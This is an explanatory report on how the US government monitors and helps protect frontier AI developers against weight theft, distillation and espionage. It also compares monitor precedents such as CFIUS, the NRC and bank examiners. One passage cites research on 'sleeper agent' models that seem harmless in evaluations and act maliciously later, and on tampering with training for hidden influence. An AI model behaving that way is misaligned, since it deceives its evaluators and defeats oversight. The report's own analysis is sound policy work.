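# Government compliance monitors and security support for private AI developers

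## Background: oversight and protection of AI companies

Governments check whether private artificial intelligence (AI) companies protect their most advanced systems well enough, and they help the companies protect those systems, mainly against foreign spies and hackers. A compliance monitor is a person or body with continuing access to a company who measures its conduct against a set standard and reports to the government. The help is called security support and includes intelligence about threats, test attacks and staff vetting. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, where the National Security Agency (NSA) has a large role in both monitoring and support.

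A case from late 2026 involved both oversight and protection. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei names no source for any of this, but part of it is on the record. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though none that posed an immediate threat. A few days earlier, the NSA had called such discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing,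 a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption*.

Private AI developers hold technology that foreign intelligence services want, and the US government has offered to help protect it. President Trump told the NSA and other agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies (White House, 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*). In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency also wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them. Officials who warn a company about Chinese hackers may therefore also form a view on whether it should release its model.

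### What the companies hold

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clear examples.

The most obvious thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars, specialist staff and huge amounts of computing. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* investigation, explains that whoever copies the weights gets many of the model's abilities without that expense and can run the copy without the safeguards on the developer's commercial version. The investigation also found that security assessors thought OpenAI and Anthropic were still vulnerable to the most capable state spies.

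Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. They can leak through a copied file or through an employee who remembers them and changes jobs. A thief who obtains these methods may be able to build the next model, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model that will soon be out of date. The encryption work is a discovery that doesn't fit either category well, and someone could presumably take the core of it out of the building in a few pages of mathematics without accessing the weights.

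An unreleased model is one that a developer has trained, or is still training, and has not yet offered to the public. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from about early 2025, divides these "internal models" into future products still in testing and specialised models that a company keeps for its own research. It argues that both are better targets than released models. A foreign state could use a stolen internal model in its armed forces or hacking operations, or to speed up its own AI research. It could also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to transfer the stolen abilities to smaller and cheaper models, partly offsetting American controls on chip exports. The piece's figures for what models can do are long out of date, but its argument is, if anything, stronger now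 that models have improved.

### Cybersecurity, counterintelligence and model testing

People tend to run together three kinds of work under the word "security", and different agencies do them.

The White House defines AI security as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. For a model's weights, this means that outsiders cannot copy them, nobody can alter them unnoticed, and the developer can still use them. Tampering gets less attention than theft and probably deserves more. The Cipher Brief cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models, which appeared harmless in evaluations and behaved maliciously later. A saboteur with access to training could try the same on a model meant for power grids or the armed forces.

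Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop foreign intelligence operations, including the recruitment or planting of employees. It starts with people, and tries to establish who sent them, who else is involved and what they were after. A good firewall is no substitute for this work, as an arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 shows. On 30 September employees found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, in a conference room where colleagues often discussed confidential research and business plans. OpenAI called the FBI, which arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national. According to the complaint, as summarised in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and executives' locations, and the company's security staff later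 found a second, similar recorder in his bag. He was charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, as the Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

These are allegations, and neither the charge nor OpenAI's statement names a foreign service. OpenAI reported no sign that the man had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data. That answers most of a cybersecurity team's questions, but it barely helps a counterintelligence officer, who wants to know whether anyone was going to receive the recordings. A company can search a bag and dismiss an employee, but it cannot get a warrant for his messages or ask a foreign-intelligence agency what it has overheard.

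Model testing assesses whether a model is dangerous, for instance whether it could help someone break into a bank or make a biological weapon. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the models' full abilities. These evaluations do not measure the company's security, which can be strong or weak regardless of how dangerous the model is.

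Oversight and protection affect each other. If testing shows that a model is dangerous, that is a reason to strengthen its security. Testing also creates something new to protect, since officials then have access to a model without its safeguards, or at least a file describing what it can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive model details and threat data accumulated in federal systems could themselves attract attackers.

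### Oversight and support

Oversight means that the government checks the company and can impose consequences on it, while support is a service that the government offers and the company may decline.

The word "voluntary" does not reliably separate oversight from protection. The Congressional Research Service describes the main American arrangement as "voluntary national security oversight", which is a fair description of how developers give access. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may choose whether to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", which the government designates as having advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director makes that designation based on a classified benchmark, and Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of it. In the same article,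 Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that a company can neither see the benchmark nor contest it.

The order itself gives developers little reason to worry. It attaches no penalty to the label, and the president added a clause saying that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing. But the government has used other powers to restrict models. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Horizon's June 2026 guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, describes what appears to be the same episode, in which the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. VandeHei's unnamed sources say that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company that invites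 officials in has to keep these powers in mind, even when the officials have come only to help.

Support also tends to turn into inspection. The Congressional Research Service says that companies that join the programme may get closer help with security, but may also face more probing questions about how they built their models and what their own tests found. This is arguably unavoidable, because officials cannot protect models they do not know exist. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about America's internal models than American national-security leaders do. This argument seems right as a reason to tell the government what a company has, but it does not by itself justify giving the same officials the power to punish. Whether a company will be candid with officials depends a good deal on whether they have that power.

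### One penetration test, two purposes

In a penetration test, an authorised team tries to break into an organisation to find its weak points before a real attacker does. For example, a government team might spend three weeks trying to reach the weights of an unreleased model, and succeed through a contractor's laptop.

A security test is a form of support if the company requests it and is free to refuse it or ignore the result. The testers report only to the company's head of security. The company then repairs the fault, or accepts the risk if it decides the repair would slow its researchers too much.

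In the other version, the same team finds the same laptop, but its report goes to an official who compares it with a standard the company must meet. If the company does not repair the fault within sixty days, it loses a government contract or has to stop work on the model. This version is oversight, although the three weeks of attacks would look the same to an engineer watching them.

A company would behave differently from the first day depending on whether a security test was supportive or supervisory. A company that is buying advice has good reason to direct the testers to the system it considers weakest. If the findings can hurt the company, its lawyers will want to narrow the scope of the test and agree in advance on what counts as a failure. So the supportive test will probably find more faults, and the supervisory one will get more of them fixed.

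Security tests that combine features of support and oversight are harder to classify. Suppose a company requests a test and receives the report, but the attackers work for an agency that also assesses models. The classification then depends on whether the attackers can share their findings with the colleagues who make those assessments. A written rule that the findings stay with the support team would keep the test a form of support. But if the team found that almost anyone could steal the model weights, and the company did nothing about it, the government would know of a serious danger it had promised not to disclose. An exception for serious flaws that the company fails to fix would solve this problem, though the test would become oversight once the exception applied.

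The American memorandum on support lists "joint AI red-team exercises" among the kinds of help that agencies may offer. In these exercises, a red team plays the attacker against a company's network or the model's safeguards. The memorandum does not specify who receives the findings.

### Who does what

Some American bodies are being renamed. President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and agencies were carrying out the order by October 2026; Marine Corps guidance treats the two as the same technology, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

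| Body | What it does | Its usual role towards an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps to secure military and classified networks | Judges which models are covered frontier models; also gives security help |
| NSA AI Security Center | Works with willing companies to secure advanced AI | Support |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | Model testing |
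| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure | Support |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates hacking and foreign spying inside the United States | Criminal and counterintelligence investigation |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA | Directs intelligence work on foreign AI threats |
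| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Vets people for security clearances and inspects contractors that hold classified information | Oversight, where the company does classified work |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain | Advises organisations on cybersecurity and helps them through serious attacks | Support |
| National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), Britain | Advises on physical security and on risks from staff | Support |
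| AI Security Institute, Britain | Tests advanced models and researches their risks | Model testing |

The NSA's double role has critics. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should be in charge of model evaluation. VandeHei replies, in effect, that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them. That is probably too strong, since Horizon points out that the Department of Energy's national laboratories have a large scientific workforce, evaluation experience and facilities for classified work.

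The civilian agencies, however, are short of money and staff. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the year before Horizon wrote. For now, a developer that wants expert help against a foreign intelligence service will probably go to the agency that also judges its models.

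## What foreign states could take, and why companies may underprotect it

The case for government help rests on the beliefs that the theft of an advanced model would hurt the whole country and that AI companies, on their own, will spend too little to prevent it. President Trump's memorandum on security partnerships seems to assume both. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that one of the memorandum's aims is to prevent anyone from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models.

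### What a thief would gain

Stolen weights are useful almost at once. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that developers fix before training. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. At the time, GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments.

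A stolen model's advantage fades as better models appear, probably within months. It fades more slowly for hacking than for selling a chatbot, because a chatbot company needs a model about as good as its competitors', while a hacking unit only needs one that can beat its victims' defences, and many victims are slow to improve. An intruder may also keep access to the company's systems and take each new model as it is finished. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

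Algorithmic secrets are much smaller than weights, and more people need to know them, as RAND notes of a model's architecture. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI, according to The Cipher Brief. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, until competitors discover it for themselves or somebody publishes it. But the thief still needs chips, data and skilled staff, so methods are worth most to a country like China that already has strong AI companies.

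Much training data is less worth stealing, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a foreign state could do the same. The exception is material that a developer makes for itself, such as difficult practice tasks and graded answers, which could be useful for several generations of models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese companies using its model Claude to produce tasks and grade answers, which suggests that they thought such material was worth some effort to obtain.

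Anyone with an account can make a partial copy of a model by asking it a great many questions, a method called distillation that requires no break-in. The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026), reporting a White House memo, says that distilled systems do not fully match the American originals but cost far less to develop. The copy goes out of date along with the original, but a distiller can start again on the next version. Anthropic says that one Chinese company redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

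A foreign state could sabotage a developer without stealing anything. It could tamper with training to gain hidden influence over a model, which would last until the developer noticed or replaced the model. The Cipher Brief expects this risk to grow as AI companies work with defence contractors. A foreign state could also stop the work. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) cites a Gladstone AI report which found that some attacks could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. The attacker would gain only time, but it might want just a few months' delay if the race were close.

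### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well AI companies protect their weights uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies. It compiled 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) on the scale is the protection needed to stop one of those classes.

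| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what RAND recommends |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly limited access to weights, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
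| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | Weights on an isolated network, except those in production use; protection equal to that for Top Secret material; eight independent layers |

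The last two rows can describe the same foreign intelligence service. SL4 is meant to stop its routine operations, and SL5 is meant to stop the few it prioritizes most. A company may therefore need better protection only because a foreign government has decided that the company's next model matters more.

RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist, and developers had to keep their models online for customers, which is hard to do on an isolated network. Government officials also know about attack methods that companies have never heard of and so cannot easily design defences against. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced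 state attacks they knew about never became public.

The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offers its lists as a starting point for security teams and warns against treating them as a compliance standard. An inspector who used the SL4 or SL5 list that way would be relying on a good deal of contested judgement.

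The levels also cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND deliberately excluded sabotage and the protection of architectures, training data and source code. Many of the same measures would help with these too, but a company that reached SL5 could still lose its best idea if a researcher left for another employer.

### How well developers are protected

In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI after RAND's study, a security researcher estimated that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving solidly to SL3, with some of the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate, since the companies do not publish their levels.

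Other assessments use harsher language. Gladstone AI reported in April 2025 that the leading developers were "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Gladstone had unusual access to people in the industry, but Arnold quotes the phrase in an article that argues for military-grade protection. The phrase also gives little indication of which attackers could exploit which weaknesses. The security assessors in the *Financial Times* investigation were specifically worried about the most capable state spies.

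These accounts are compatible. A company between SL2 and SL3 might keep out most criminals but still be vulnerable to a serious effort by a foreign state or to theft by its own staff. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. American prosecutors have already charged employees of AI companies with stealing trade secrets.

*Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter post by multipliercg, describes a group called the SL5 Task Force that is trying to turn RAND's description of the top security level into a standard that companies can adopt. The post also says that security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development. It offers no evidence for this, but the claim fits RAND's observation that higher levels demand much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience.

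A low security level does not by itself show that a company is unwilling to spend on security. If nobody could build SL5 in 2024, a developer without it may have been unable to reach it. Failure to reach SL3 is stronger evidence, because most of the measures for it already existed. A rich company still working towards SL3 well after RAND published its list had presumably decided that other things were more urgent.

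### The distillation allegations of 2026

The best-documented loss in 2026 involved alleged distillation rather than stolen weights. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running large distillation campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

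OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Google's example was an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

The White House made the same charge on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of American models. He promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate their defences. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the groups responsible and allow sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. The Chinese embassy called the White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

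On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

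Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. China's Ministry of Commerce, which gave the fullest answer, said the charges were groundless and had no legal basis, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that the United States was applying a double standard. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

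OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September, saying it had found a campaign, begun on 1 July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign involved more than 15,000 users, with up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI had shut it down by 28 July. OpenAI said that nobody had broken its encryption or entered its databases. It could not tell whether all the users belonged to one group, but it linked a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

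The evidence that Chinese developers queried American models on a large scale, against the owners' terms, looks fairly good. Several companies reported it separately, and Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it has an interest in the claim being believed, because it uses the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

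It is far less clear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, before the surge in requests that OpenAI described, so most of that campaign cannot have helped train the released version. American officials accused Moonshot of building K3 through distillation, but AI researchers replied that the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

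The Chinese state's role is also uncertain. The three agencies wrote that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying Beijing ordered it. If the campaigns were ordinary commercial cheating, better checks on customers may matter more than help from an intelligence agency.

Stronger protection of the weights would have done little to prevent this, because the distillers had access as customers. RAND recommends limiting how many queries can be made with one set of login details, but a network of 20,000 accounts can spread its queries so thinly that no single account's use looks excessive. Companies can spot the pattern more easily if they compare what they see. OpenAI said it had shared its findings with the government and, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, with other developers.

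### The argument from underinvestment

The economic argument for government involvement has three premises: a theft harms the nation as well as the company, the company considers only its own loss when deciding how much to spend on security, and some defences need legal powers or intelligence that only a state has. If all three are true, a developer acting sensibly in its own interest will buy too little security and will be unable to buy some defences at any price.

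An illustration with invented figures shows how the first two premises work together. Suppose a measure costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a theft by 5 percentage points, say from 20% to 15%. The theft would cost the company $2 billion, so the measure is worth this much to it:

0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million

The company would be paying $300 million for something worth $100 million, and it declines. But suppose the theft would also cost the rest of the country $20 billion. The measure is then worth this much to the company and the country together:

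0.05 × ($2 billion + $20 billion) = $1.1 billion

This is $800 million more than the measure's price, and that net benefit is lost even though nobody has made a mistake. The company would buy the measure on its own only if it cut the chance of theft by at least 15 percentage points.

The result holds even if the estimate of the national loss is much too high. With the other figures unchanged, the measure is worth its price as long as the theft would cost the rest of the country more than $4 billion, a fifth of the assumed figure. The result is more sensitive to how much the measure reduces the chance of theft. If the reduction were only one percentage point, the measure would be worth $220 million to everyone combined, less than its price.

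The government could close the gap by paying the company a little over $200 million towards the measure, or by ordering the company to buy it at its own expense. Neither option requires placing an intelligence officer at the company. The case for doing that depends on the premise about powers and intelligence, which supports a different kind of help.

### How well the premises hold

The claim that theft harms the nation is most convincing for models that could help with serious attacks, because a thief can run a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are also unlikely to keep those safeguards. The national loss is the harm to victims of a cyberattack or a weapon, who have no say in how much the developer spends on security.

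The commercial harm is harder to measure. When a cheap Chinese model takes customers from an American developer, those customers pay less, and many of them are American too. The Straits Times reports that dozens of startups asked the Trump administration in July to be cautious about restricting foreign models. Part of the developer's loss is therefore someone else's gain, and it would be wrong to count all of it as a national loss. None of the accounts above gives a defensible estimate of the total, and the $20 billion in the illustration is only meant to show how the arithmetic works.

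Companies have some reasons to protect themselves without any prompting. Arnold reports, but rejects, the argument from opponents of regulation that developers already want to prevent both Chinese domination and technical disasters. Customers and investors might also reward good security. But a bank that uses an AI model mainly wants its own data to be safe, and a thief could take the model's weights without exposing that data. The bank might even benefit if the theft led to a cheaper competitor. Investors do care if a thief destroys the value of their shares, but their loss is the same $2 billion that the company already counts. Pressure from investors can make a careless company protect its own interests, but it would not close the gap.

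Two things could narrow the gap between the security companies pay for and the security the country needs. Some executives care about the national interest and may spend more than their shareholders would like. The government is also a customer, and can pay for the protection it wants as part of a contract. Neither is very dependable in a race, when the main objection to security may be that it delays the next release by weeks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American security regimes it studied in other dangerous industries grew out of regulators' belief that markets would not do enough. That belief may have been wrong, and it may apply less to AI companies, which are richer and more technically skilled than most chemical plants.

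The need for state powers varies with the threat. Only a government can share classified knowledge of how other states attack, or obtain the warrants and intercepted messages that OpenAI's own staff could not get in the case of the hidden recorders. This is a good reason to involve officials in defending against SL4 and SL5 attackers, but a weaker reason to involve them in stopping distillation. Anthropic says that no company can solve distillation alone, but it mostly asks for coordination between companies, cloud providers and policymakers. OpenAI shut down the campaign against it within days of the late-July peak.

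A government team isn't certain to do better either. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several American intelligence agencies. If the pessimists among RAND's experts are right that nothing can seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, it may be that no one, including the NSA, can provide the 5-point improvement in the illustration.

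### Is there still much to steal?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that stolen weights are worth little, because they age quickly and anyone can download the weights of open-weight models that are only months behind the best. In early 2025 The Cipher Brief cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI. More recent evidence points to a short delay in at least one important field, cybersecurity. In June 2026 Anthropic was still restricting its Mythos model to selected organisations because of its cybersecurity capabilities. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, rivalled Mythos at hacking. A spy who stole Mythos in October would have taken a large risk for something close to what China already had.

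The objection is partly circular, though. Z.AI is one of the six companies that American agencies accuse of distillation. If the agencies are right, the delay is short partly because American developers have failed to stop the copying, and it might lengthen if they stopped it. How much it would lengthen depends on how much distillation contributes, which the public evidence does not settle.

A better reply is that unreleased models are the better targets. Suppose that an unreleased model is six months ahead of its developer's best public one, and that Chinese developers are six months behind the public one. Stealing the public model would gain them six months, and stealing the unreleased one would gain them a year. Stealing a research method could gain them more, because they could keep using it after the model it came from is obsolete. If a stolen discovery weakens widely used encryption,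 as with the work that OpenAI and Anthropic described in December, its value to a spy agency depends very little on when the next model is released.

This reply preserves the argument for government help but changes what that help should be. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard. They are enormous, few people need to copy them, and monitoring can detect an unusual transfer. Dozens of researchers may need to know the methods that now look at least as valuable, so better servers will do much less to protect them.

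## What a compliance monitor is and does

A government that wants an AI company to guard its models and research methods can ask how the work is going, or it can send a compliance monitor to look. Five questions show how much the appointment is worth:

- Who appoints the monitor, and who pays?
- What standard does the monitor apply?
- What can the monitor see, and how often?
- Who receives the reports?
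- Can anyone use the reports to stop something?

The definition of a compliance monitor requires that someone other than the company set the standard, that the monitor's access continue from month to month, and that its reports reach the government without the company's approval. Other arrangements can vary. A company can pay its own monitor, provided it cannot dismiss the monitor over an unwelcome finding. The monitor does not need the power to stop an activity, as long as someone who reads its reports has that power.

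### Evaluators, auditors, advisers and boards

A model evaluator mostly studies the model, not the company's security. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers usually give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, though some evaluations also cover a company's safety procedures.

An external auditor is closer to a monitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of both safety and security practices at leading AI companies, and the White House accord of September 2026 includes a voluntary pledge to use an auditor or evaluator. But an auditor normally examines a fixed period, gives the company or the public an opinion, and leaves. A monitor who finds a security problem can return a few days later to check whether it has been fixed.

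A security adviser may know more than either, but works for the company, which can ignore the advice. A board committee can dismiss the chief executive, but its members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and they get most of their information from its managers. A committee is probably more useful for reading the monitor's report than for replacing the monitor.

### Four working precedents

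The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects the roughly 10,000 American companies that hold security clearances for classified work. Under 32 CFR Part 117, contractors do much of the checking themselves. Each company names a senior manager accountable for security, a security officer, and an official responsible for insider threats. It inspects itself at least once a year, and the senior manager certifies the result. DCSA's representatives then check whether the certification is accurate. They usually give notice but may arrive unannounced. They interview employees, examine records and computer systems, and rate the company on a scale from "superior" to "unsatisfactory". A contractor that does not fix serious problems can lose its clearance and its classified contracts.

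Part 117 also lets a company under foreign ownership, control or influence keep its clearance only if it accepts restrictions that match the foreign owner's power. If the owner has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a formal board resolution may be enough. If the owner effectively controls the company, a special security agreement can require government-approved outside directors who outnumber the owner's representatives. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, cleared American citizens with no ties to the owner vote its shares. A government security committee of the board oversees most of these arrangements and reports to DCSA every year. Its members are company directors who also have written duties to the government, so the committee serves partly as a monitor.

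These rules would not currently cover most of what matters at an AI company, because they protect classified information and, as far as is publicly known, the government has not classified the weights of commercial models. Arnold would bring the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, under the rules by treating them as state secrets.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It can let a risky deal through if the companies sign an agreement with conditions, such as keeping certain data in the United States or barring the foreign owner from certain buildings. The agreement may require the company to hire a third-party monitor. The company usually proposes and pays the monitor, the government agencies approve the choice, and the agreement sets out which sites, systems and staff the monitor can reach.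 A 2018 law requires CFIUS to ensure that the monitor owes no fiduciary duty to the companies, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first. CFIUS can impose penalties, but the monitor cannot. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of the incidents promptly.

The compliance monitors at nuclear power plants are resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has traditionally kept at least two at each site and moved them on after no more than seven years. Its regulations (10 CFR 50.70) require the plant to provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector. Once inspectors have passed the normal identity and safety checks, they get "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another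 that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors take problems to their own managers, and the commission can fine the owner or order a shutdown. The inspectors do not run the plant or give orders to its operators. The NRC publishes most inspection reports but withholds the details of security weaknesses.

Large banks have examiners on site for much of the year. At a national bank, they work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is funded by fees from the banks. Federal law lets them examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They report faults to the bank's board as confidential "matters requiring attention", with a deadline. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar, told CNBC that regulators can also make a bank drop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close it. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*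 (2026) relays the CNBC report in Chinese.

| Monitor | Appointed and paid by | Standard | Access | Reports go to | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA representative | Government | 32 CFR Part 117 | Periodic reviews, some without notice | DCSA and the contractor | DCSA can withdraw the clearance |
| CFIUS third-party monitor | Company, with agencies' approval | The agreement for that one deal | Continuing, within the agreement's terms | The agencies overseeing the deal | CFIUS can fine the company or, in serious cases, reopen the deal |
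| Nuclear resident inspector | NRC, which charges plants fees | Plant's licence and federal safety rules | Daily, equal to an employee's | NRC, which publishes most of them | NRC can order a shutdown |
| Resident bank examiner | Banking agency, largely from fees on banks | Banking law, including "safety and soundness" | Most of the year, all the bank's affairs | The agency and the bank's board | Agency can restrict or close the bank |

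In each case an agency, not the person on site, has the power to stop an activity. This is sensible because no single inspector can shut a plant on a hunch, and there is little to gain from winning an inspector's favor. Industry bears much of the cost in three of the four cases, but the company hires the monitor itself only under CFIUS.

CFIUS monitors are probably the easiest to copy at an AI company, because an agreement can list exactly what the monitor may see and the government need not hire anyone. They are also the most dependent on the company they monitor. President Trump's February 2025 investment policy opposed open-ended CFIUS agreements as too costly and called for specific tasks that companies could finish by a set date. Monitoring AI security is hard to reconcile with that policy because the work starts again with every new model.

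### The embedded evaluators of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors who work among bank staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day. Both companies have since let outsiders in, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.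 Other evaluators get less access under the three tiers Anthropic plans, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

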